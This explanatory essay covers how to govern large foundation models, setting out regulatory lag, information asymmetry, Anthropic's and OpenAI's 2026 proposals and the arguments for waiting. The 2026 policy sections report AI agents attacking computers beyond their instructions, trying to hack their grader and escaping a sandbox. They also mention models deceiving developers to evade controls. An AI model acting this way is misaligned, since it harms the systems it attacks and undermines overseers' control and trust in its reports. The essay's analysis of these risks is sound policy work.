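# Governing large foundation models: regulatory lag, missing information and the cost of preventing harm

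## What large models changed for regulators

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains once, at great expense, on very broad data, and that others then adapt to their own tasks. The models underneath ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are examples. Most governments paid little attention to foundation models until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) recounts that within months of the release, people were using ChatGPT in education, law and healthcare, Italy had temporarily banned it over privacy, and EU negotiators were hurrying to fit foundation models into a planned AI law. Many of regulators' difficulties since then stem from how companies build and sell these models.

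### One training run, many uses

The term "foundation model" comes from Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report by more than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford University. The report defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, usually by self-supervision, that others can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. In self-supervision, the training program creates exercises from the data automatically. For example, it hides a word in a sentence and adjusts the model until the model predicts the missing word well. Nobody has to label the data by hand, so the developer can use as much as it can collect and afford to process. The Stanford group chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished, and somebody else still has to build the product people use.

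EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model", with a slightly different emphasis. The AI Act's definition, as quoted by the European Commission, depends on whether the model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Chinese texts use the term "large models". All three terms cover the systems relevant here.

Earlier machine learning systems were easier to regulate. *Foundation models in brief* (Schneider, 2022) describes how engineers used to collect labelled examples of one task and train a model that could do that task and perhaps a few similar ones. Once officials knew what a product was for, such as filtering spam, they could tell who it might harm and which agency should deal with it.

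A foundation model has no such single purpose, and its developer has a financial reason to find as many uses for it as possible. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of what happens when many decision-makers share the same AI components, explains that a model this expensive pays for itself only through repeated use. So a few companies train models and many others build on them. Bommasani and colleagues warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of the model beneath it. If most employers' screening tools rely on one model, an applicant whom that model misjudges may be rejected by all of those employers.

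Nobody has a full list of what a new model can do, because its behaviour comes out of training and no engineer writes it in. The Stanford group called this emergence. Their example was GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), against 1.5 billion in its predecessor. GPT-3 could do a new task from a description in the prompt, an ability its developers had neither trained for nor expected. Schneider cites researchers who found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt made a model score significantly better on various benchmarks, although the model itself had not changed. A test on the day of release therefore measures only what the testers know how to prompt for, and users may later find better prompts.

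A developer trains the model, and a deployer builds it into a product or uses it inside an organisation. Users then work with the product, and its results may affect people who never used it, such as job applicants. EU law reflects part of this sequence by distinguishing the "model" from the "AI system" built on it. The Act's recital, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, a law firm's online edition, notes that models reach the market both through programming interfaces and as downloads. When customers use an interface, every request runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, and they can cut a customer off. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer cannot get it back.

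### An applicant, a patient and a hacker

Suppose a company trains one general model and sells access to it. A software firm builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants. Another turns it into an aid for diagnosing patients. A hacker opens an ordinary account and uses it to look for flaws in a bank's software.

EU law regulates many AI systems according to their use. Currie and colleagues list CV screening and medical diagnostics among the uses it classes as high-risk, which brings strict requirements. If a rule of that kind stood alone, it would place duties only on the firms that supply or run the hiring tool. One of them might find that the tool marks down people with gaps in their careers. It could reword its instructions to the model or filter the results, but it could not inspect the training data or retrain the model, and the company that could do both would have no duty under the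 hiring rule. The firm with the diagnostic aid might run into a version of the same flaw and have to start from scratch. Breaking into a bank is already a crime, and a hacker willing to commit it would ignore a special duty on people who use AI for hacking.

Moving the duty up to the developer creates a different problem. The developer can test the model before release, but whether a hiring tool treats people fairly depends on the job, the applicants and how the recruiter uses the ranking, none of which exists yet when training ends. Bommasani and colleagues argued more generally that it is easier to reason about the effects of a specific system on specific users than about a model that could end up in any number of unforeseen systems. A system's use can also change. Currie and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot, which is low-risk until somebody repurposes it for mental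 health advice.

The hacker poses another problem for the developer, because legitimate users want the same ability. *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it* (Edesess, 2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos model, which found bugs in widely used software so quickly that the company shared it only with about 50 large technology firms, to let them make repairs first. Testing can show that a model has this ability, but not which future users will fix software with it and which will break in.

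A rule on developers also has to specify which developers it covers before anyone knows what their models can do. Lawmakers have mostly settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount above which legal duties apply. For example, ten thousand chips, each performing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second for a hundred days, perform roughly $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The main advantage of this measure is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. However, it is only a rough guide to a model's ability. In 2022 Schneider attributed the success of foundation models to sheer size and data, but any improvement in training methods gets more ability out of the same compute.

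### Xue Lan's list

Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, gave the best-known Chinese statement of the problem regulators face. He also chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026). On 24 March 2024 he spoke at the China Development Forum, a yearly state-run conference in Beijing. *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), the record by the organiser, the China Development Research Foundation, lists five challenges he named.

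The first challenge Xue described is that AI develops very fast while the system for governing it changes slowly, because every law has to go through rounds of debate and consultation. The second is missing information. Companies do not know what officials worry about most, officials are unclear about the risks the technology may bring, and sometimes both sides lack knowledge at the same time, which Xue called "mutual ignorance" (共同无知). The third is that misusing AI is cheap, whereas preventing its risks costs far more than the harm it might cause. The last two are international: the many international bodies with overlapping and sometimes contradictory roles, and the rivalry between China and the United States.

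Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published a longer English version that lists four challenges and treats geopolitics separately. In it, Xue compares traditional regulation to cat and mouse, with companies hiding problems and officials hunting for them. He objects that this comparison assumes both companies and officials know more than they do. One of his remedies is agile governance, in which regulators write rules quickly, in contact with industry, and can revise them.

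Chinese legal scholars have since worked from much the same list. *大模型合规监管适应性治理的法治因应* (2026), a law-journal article on the supervision of large models, starts from technology that outruns the law, information asymmetry and divergent international rules. In place of Xue's point about cost, it lists a different problem, "unbalanced protection of interests". Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), in *分布式 AI治理*, an article on "distributed" AI governance, comes close to Xue's first two points: regulators understand complicated settings far less well than the organisations working in them, and central rules take far too long to form. Jiang adds that businesses have stronger reasons to develop AI than officials have to govern it. This agreement shows that the list has become common ground, but it is weak evidence that each item is true, because scholars in one national debate read one another.

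### Speed is one problem and timing another

Xue's point about pace is older than foundation models. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) called it "the pacing problem", meaning that science and technology change faster than the law that governs them. According to their volume, computing and biology were speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts were slowing down. The resulting rules fit a version of the technology that is already out of date. Xue thinks AI is the extreme case. He told Kuo in *Agile Governance*, a 2026 podcast, that the interval between frontier models had shrunk from about half a year to as little as a few weeks, and that AI could reach every area of life.

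The Collingridge dilemma is distinct from the pacing problem, although people often confuse them; Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) describes one as, "in a sense", a restatement of the other. David Collingridge set out the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's own example. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design of the motor car, but no one could have predicted leaded petrol or smog. Today everyone can see the damage, but too much else depends on cars. Faster lawmaking would have solved the pacing problem, but legislators in 1908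 still would not have known what to regulate.

Technologies become hard to change partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, points to the constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing. Foundation models seem to become hard to change quickly, since thousands of products can come to depend on a model within months of its release. Li and Liu (2026), in *大语言模型的"科林格里奇困境"及其因应*, argue that the law already faces Collingridge's dilemma with large language models.

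Collingridge advised giving up on prediction and preferring decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much to spend, because that depends on how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge thought unknowable. Croy thinks that for most technologies, what we know falls somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. That seems right for foundation models too, so the quality of early evidence is worth debating.

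### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Information asymmetry means that one party knows things that the other needs to know but doesn't. In regulation, the company is usually the better-informed party. *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (Howell, 2024) treats this as a constraint on all regulation. In a policy brief for the Montreal institute Mila, von Knebel writes that when this asymmetry is large, officials can no longer ask companies the critical questions, and special interests can more easily shape public rules for private benefit.

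Mutual ignorance is the case in which the company does not know either. Howell notes that even insiders are still learning what their systems can do. An industry figure has agreed in public. Edesess quotes Fu Hongyu, a policy lead at Alibaba, who told a Hong Kong conference in April 2026 that the field was in a state of "common ignorance" about where the technology was going. (Xue's own use of the phrase is a little wider, since his companies are also ignorant of what the government wants.)

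Regulators need different remedies for information that developers withhold and information that nobody has yet. A law can order a developer to hand over the result of a test it has already run. If nobody has run the test, there is no result to disclose, and someone has to pay to run it.

### Three claims about cost

Xue's remark about cost is less clear than the others on his list. He begins by comparing the cost of misusing AI with the cost of guarding against misuse. Misuse is cheaper than prevention in many fields, but that does not show whether prevention is worthwhile. Cities are right to pay for fire protection, for example, even though it costs far more than a match.

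The remark then shifts to comparing the cost of prevention with the harm. Taken literally, it means that prevention costs more than the harm it averts. If a safeguard cost \$10 million and prevented \$4 million of expected damage, for example, a government that cared only about the total would go without it. The Chinese and English versions both have this wording, so it is probably not a translation error. Yet Xue can hardly have meant it as a general rule. In another speech about a week later, which Geopolitechs also reports, he listed among the possible risks that AI might escape control and threaten the survival of human society, and no prevention budget would exceed that loss. In *AI Governance Isn't Anti-Innovation; Global Cooperation Must Return*, written in September 2025, Xue (2025) also rejected the idea that it is too early to govern AI. He probably meant only that governing AI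 is expensive, which is the conclusion in the foundation's summary.

People often take him to mean that those who pay for prevention are not those who suffer the harm, which is a different claim. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, a cost that an activity puts on people who have no part in deciding on it. If the figures were reversed, so that the safeguard cost the developer \$4 million and spared strangers \$10 million of damage, society should want the safeguard, but the developer, looking only at its own accounts, might still leave it out. The state would then have a reason to step in, whereas on the literal claim it should hold back.

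People also mix in a third claim, that small firms may carry more than their share of the cost. If a duty to document and test a model costs every company \$1 million, a giant will barely notice, but a start-up with \$5 million in revenue may close. That could happen whether or not the safeguard is worth having. The unequal burden is a reason to exempt small firms or scale their duties, but it doesn't settle how much protection the public should get. Evidence for any one of the three claims is not evidence for the others.

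### Four answers

People who accept most of this description still disagree about what to do. Some want binding checks on developers before release, because only the developer can repair a flaw that every later product would inherit. Others would regulate uses and wait for evidence before putting duties on the models themselves, since the harm depends on the use and early rules rest on guesses. Xue and others prefer quick, provisional rules that officials make with industry and revise as both sides learn. Some would make developers pay for harm their models cause, because developers are best placed to reduce the risks and this would give them a reason to look for them.

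## The case for binding checks on developers before release

Supporters of binding checks argue that some harms from large models could happen too quickly to correct after release. A faulty hiring tool hurts applicants one after another, and its maker can fix it once complaints arrive. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, most of the damage might be done before the developer learned of the problem. Supporters also hold that only the developer can deal with such a danger at its source, because it controls training and access, and that it cannot recall copies once people have downloaded them. They doubt that companies will hold back voluntarily for long, since a company that spends three extra months on testing gives its rivals time to catch up.

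*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues with contributors from universities, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues for binding checks on frontier models, the most capable foundation models at a given time. It recommends that developers assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the results, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. It describes voluntary standards as a useful start but recommends a government authority that could enforce standards, possibly through licences. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. In 2026 one of the most detailed proposals came from a developer, Anthropic.

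### Why Anthropic stopped relying on disclosure

Anthropic had previously asked for much less. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he argued, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He cited the Collingridge dilemma. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws requiring developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Lawmakers could later use this information to write narrower, stricter rules.

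By June, Amodei thought they had learned enough. His main evidence was the bug-finding model Mythos. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, says Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. It concludes that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

Disclosure gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous model, and the company writes the report itself. Longer reports would fix neither weakness. Amodei later conceded the second: Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

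In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two more reasons for urgency. The first was that AI was speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei acknowledged that the incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

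The incidents show that models have dangerous abilities and sometimes use them against instructions. Amodei's claim that this could lead to a catastrophe is a forecast. Supporters answer that the only way to confirm such a forecast is to let the catastrophe happen. That is a good reason to act early against irreversible harms, but not to test everything a model might do, and Anthropic's proposal is accordingly narrow.

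### How the checks would work

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside the June essay, covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

The duties would apply to developers that use more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train a model and either earn more than \$500 million a year from AI or spend more than \$1 billion a year on AI research and development. If two companies each trained a model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, one that earned \$40 million and spent \$200 million on research would be exempt, while one that had no revenue but spent \$1.5 billion on research would be covered. A government agency would review these criteria every year, which matters because people dispute whether any compute threshold can remain useful for long.

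**Risk assessment.** A covered developer would test its models for the four risks and publish a safety framework explaining how it judges those risks and decides what to release. It would also publish a risk report every six months, and a system card describing a model's abilities and test results for each release that is materially more capable or has materially weaker safeguards. Amodei (2026) also put risk assessment first among five principles for a federal law in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he wanted it done earlier. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. A check at release would come too late if the model had already done damage inside the company's own systems.

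Each covered developer would have to start working with at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would get the unredacted reports and access to the most capable models, and would publish its own view of whether the company had judged the risks correctly. Companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also suggests pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on one client. There may not be enough competent evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that the profession is immature.

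Amodei's autumn essays also propose evaluators who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The evaluators would examine the training process as well as the finished model, and could check that safety practices work as the company says they do. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

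In his June essay, Amodei compares the whole system to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the framework is looser than aircraft certification. An airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. Under the June text, the evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, but the developer can release a model before that review, so customers could be using it for months before an outsider published an opinion on it. The mandatory testing he proposed in November sounds closer to aircraft certification, though a law would still have to make release conditional on the result.

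**Blocking and reversing a release.** The framework offers lawmakers a menu. In one version, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator found that a model, with its safeguards working, still posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

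The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Those limits would work on a model that customers reach through the developer's computers but would do little about downloaded copies, so the check on downloadable models has to come before release.

To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. The drawback of the second safeguard is that if a careless evaluator missed a danger that government experts had noticed, the experts could not act on it unless one of the four grounds applied. By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, still under a defined procedure. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports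 this power but thinks that officials cannot avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. Under the fourth ground, for example, someone has to decide what counts as "significant".

After release, a developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), a loss of control that injured someone, or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Developers would also have to keep testing their own security and protect whistleblowers. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

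Amodei's November essay also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

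The longer wait would probably slow AI progress only modestly. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) attributes the small delay to researchers continuing to work with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the two estimates are not independent. Four or five months is far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

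### What other supporters want

OpenAI published its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains their two principles, that the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve and that a developer should show it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

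Altman and Brockman would measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures capability more directly than training compute does, but it does not show what somebody could do with the model. Altman and Brockman also leave out most of what would make the limits binding. As Constantin points out, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Anthropic's framework has at least a provisional answer to each of these questions.

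OpenAI and Anthropic agree on why they want common rules. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off training environment), and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Companies do, then, sometimes keep promises that put them at a disadvantage. Amodei's argument still holds because, as Stanton quotes him, "all it takes is the defection of one company". The leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement by early December.

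Some supporters outside the companies think even Amodei's plan is too weak. Lifland backs the risk assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators, but wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, much longer than the US lead over China, so domestic law alone cannot provide enough time. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, and would protect the American lead with chip export controls and stronger security.

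### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to serve themselves. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a post that VandeHei and Allen quote. On this view, a large company could welcome a rule that would ruin a start-up. Sacks also argues that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

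Exempting start-ups would answer most of Sacks's objection as he states it. If a law kept the limits in Anthropic's June framework, a firm with \$20 million in revenue and a modest research budget would have no obligations, however much compute it used. Neither would a manufacturer that adapted a small model for its own factories. The rules would mainly affect small firms indirectly, when an agency blocked a model they had planned to build on.

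The reply is weaker for companies that have just grown large enough to qualify. If compliance costs \$20 million a year, that is 4 percent of revenue for a company earning \$500 million but 0.04 percent for one earning \$50 billion. Lawmakers could phase the duties in, but a fixed cost would still favour the largest companies.

The exemption also poses a safety risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify. Anthropic expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and says that a threshold based on capability may then make sense. Sacks's objection would again apply in full if lawmakers extended the duties to small developers of dangerous models, but keeping the size limit would exempt those models from the checks. Public funding for evaluations of small developers would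 ease this conflict, since they would no longer bear the fixed cost.

Large companies can also capture regulation by making it too weak, and a size limit does not prevent that. In October, *Politico* obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had given to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than \$1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result, and would override some state laws. The June framework referred to "significant" risk and did not require that it be imminent.

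*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and argued that it might make a dangerous release even harder to prevent. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

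The draft is better evidence of capture than anything in Sacks's argument about cost, but it does not show that the case for binding checks is a cover for the companies' interests. Lifland has no frontier model to protect and wants stricter rules than Amodei does. Mowshowitz, an independent writer, reached a similar view in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), calling Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". The draft does give lawmakers a reason to adopt the developers' idea of binding checks without letting the developers write the test for blocking a model.

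## The case for regulating uses and waiting for evidence

A test for blocking a model is hard to write partly because the danger depends on what people do with the model. Some scholars and policy groups conclude that the law should mostly leave models alone. They would regulate the hospitals, employers and banks that use AI, punish people who misuse it, and put duties on developers only once evidence of a specific danger justifies them. The best-known statement of this position is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute and written by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. They expect AI to change society, but only as fast as organisations can adapt to it, as happened when factories switched to electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as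 normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

### Why regulate uses

Suppose a criminal wants to trick employees of a large company into giving up their passwords. He looks up which of them post about their work, asks a model to write each one a persuasive email, and uses whatever passwords come back. A marketing department might ask for much the same email. The steps are connected only in the criminal's own software, which the model never receives. *AI as Normal Technology* concludes that a developer who tries to prevent such misuse inside the model will either turn away honest customers or fail to stop determined criminals. It recommends relying mainly on defences where the attack arrives, such as email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. Against biological weapons, it recommends controlling access to dangerous materials and equipment,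 which works whether a terrorist learned the method from a model or a textbook.

This argument is strongest for abilities that ordinary customers need every day. It is weaker for detailed help with making a virus more contagious, because few honest users need that help and a developer loses little by refusing nearly everyone.

Existing law already covers many harmful uses. Tricking people out of their money is fraud even if a model wrote the email, and an employer that illegally discriminates is liable whether a manager or a program ranked the applicants. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk industries have strict rules that apply with or without AI. They cite self-driving cars, where several state and federal regulators set standards, gathered evidence and could revoke a company's licence. Cruise, which had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell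 behind. The regulators could judge it by how its cars behaved on the road.

Narayanan and Kapoor use social media to show how waiting for evidence can fail. Investigators can usually find the cause of a car crash, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Some uses of AI will resemble social media, and a government that simply waits may never get clear evidence about them, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect it actively. They support transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. A review in the online law journal Jotwell notes that their position also leaves room for new laws on harms that AI is causing now, such as deepfakes.

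Lawmakers can also write bad rules about uses. If a law labels all AI in hiring "high-risk", a program that turns paper CVs into text may face the same paperwork as one that rejects applicants. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risk may vary more between tasks within an industry than between industries.

### What an early rule can cost

Economists have a different reason for caution. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) starts from the finding that companies do too little research even without regulation, because others copy or build on an invention without paying its inventor. If a discovery would be worth \$100 million to society but its inventor could collect only \$20 million, no company would spend \$30 million to make it. A rule that raises the cost of research makes this shortfall worse. Companies also ignore some of the harm they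 cause, so they may do too much dangerous research. A regulator has to encourage useful research and discourage dangerous research, usually knowing less about both than the researchers do.

Bryan and Teodoridis illustrate the danger with nuclear power. In the 1950s engineers were studying dozens of reactor designs. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules favoured the same designs. Light-water reactors came to dominate the world, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency. Engineers have only recently returned to some of the alternatives, such as molten salt reactors. Regulation was not the only cause, since the US Navy had already chosen light-water reactors for its submarines. Still, the case shows that a wrong rule can do damage even when everyone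 obeys it. Companies never built the better reactors, and no record of violations or fines would reveal that loss.

The same could happen with AI. Bryan and Teodoridis suggested in 2024 that larger models might be easier to align and interpret than smaller ones. If so, a safety rule limiting model size would block part of the solution. They also found that the EU's first draft of its AI Act, from 2021, was more than 100 pages long but did not mention large language models.

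Many American advocates of light regulation also distrust the government's judgement. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued after the November midterms that Congress could address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Londono adds that any bill has to survive a possible veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

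Narayanan and Kapoor share some of this distrust. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they call a government measure "extraordinary" if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools, or bypasses the normal legislative process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

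They also fear that restrictions would escalate. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are well known, and rivals match the best models within months. To keep a dangerous ability from spreading, a government would have to license releases, restrict downloadable models and perhaps control what researchers publish. The US government once tried to control encryption software in a similar way. It restricted exports, proposed that every product include a way for officials to decrypt data, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

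The encryption precedent fits misuse better than loss of control, since encryption software never attacked computers on its own. A delay of a few months can also be useful, as it was when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and object less to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

### The option value of waiting

Many of these arguments rely on the economic idea of option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. A government that waits can still pass a rule next year, but a rule passed now may be hard to repeal once companies have adapted to it and officials have built careers on enforcing it.

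A small calculation shows when waiting pays. Let $p$ be the probability that a suspected danger is real, and $D$ the damage it would do during the wait if it is. Let $c_1$ be the cost of the rule during the wait and $c_2$ its cost afterwards. Assume that the rule prevents all the damage, that waiting reveals whether the danger is real, and that nobody can repeal the rule. Acting now costs $c_1 + c_2$. Waiting costs $p(D + c_2)$ on average, because the government will adopt the rule later only if the danger turns out to be real. Waiting is therefore cheaper when

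$$pD < c_1 + (1-p)\,c_2.$$

The last term is the average cost of keeping an unnecessary rule. Suppose the danger has a 20 percent chance of being real and would do \$20 billion of damage while the government waits, and the rule would cost \$1 billion at first and \$10 billion later. Acting now would cost \$11 billion and waiting would cost \$6 billion on average, so the government should wait. If the damage were \$100 billion, waiting would cost \$22 billion on average and the government should act.

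The result also depends on the assumption about repeal. If the government could drop an unnecessary rule at no cost, acting now would cost only \$3 billion on average, and the government should do so even in the first case. Making rules easier to revise therefore removes much of the reason to wait.

*AI as Normal Technology* rejects all probability estimates for AI catastrophes, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. It favours resilience, meaning measures that help whether or not the danger is real, such as early-warning systems, better-defended hospitals and power grids, and more technical experts in government. This work can start now, but it takes money and cooperation among many agencies, and a 2026 essay by the same authors concedes that the US government has done little of it.

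### When the evidence may come too late

The main objection is that firm evidence of a danger may arrive only when the disaster happens. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, or make prevention impossible, if models' capabilities jump suddenly. Governments could ease the dilemma by requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before release, so that a lack of evidence no longer counts in favour of going ahead.

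Narayanan and Kapoor class a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, makes a similar reply to them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which objects to giving such risks a lower priority and to delaying preparation because a risk is not yet immediate. Being unsure whether a risk is zero is a good reason to investigate it, but it does not make the risk small.

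In the calculation above, the two sides disagree about $D$, the damage done while the government waits. $D$ stays small if people can reverse the harm, or if clear warning signs come early enough to prevent most of it. The faulty hiring tool meets both conditions reasonably well, whereas an engineered virus fails the first and might fail the second. Cyberattacks fall in between, since a company can restore its files from backups but a hospital cannot undo a death that happened while its systems were down.

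Supporters of waiting accept exceptions of this kind. Bryan and Teodoridis would allow advance restrictions on developers for "specific, foreseeable, and preventable harms". They also cite theoretical work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who find that when harms are irreversible and likely to hit many industries at once, it may be best for a government to delay AI in high-risk industries until lower-risk ones have tried it. For example, nuclear plants would wait while online shops found out whether they could control the technology. This approach still regulates uses, but the regulator restricts high-risk users without first waiting for evidence.

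Warning signs also have to come early enough for lawmakers to respond. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law can do little with six months' notice, even if that is plenty of time for a software company to fix a flaw. *AI as Normal Technology* conceded that if people adopted AI very rapidly, regulators might be unable to intervene in time, although it found no such rapid adoption in high-stakes work.

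### How supporters responded to 2026

The year's incidents tested both conditions. After the attack on Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. The second admission matters because rules on uses apply once somebody is using a product, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them.

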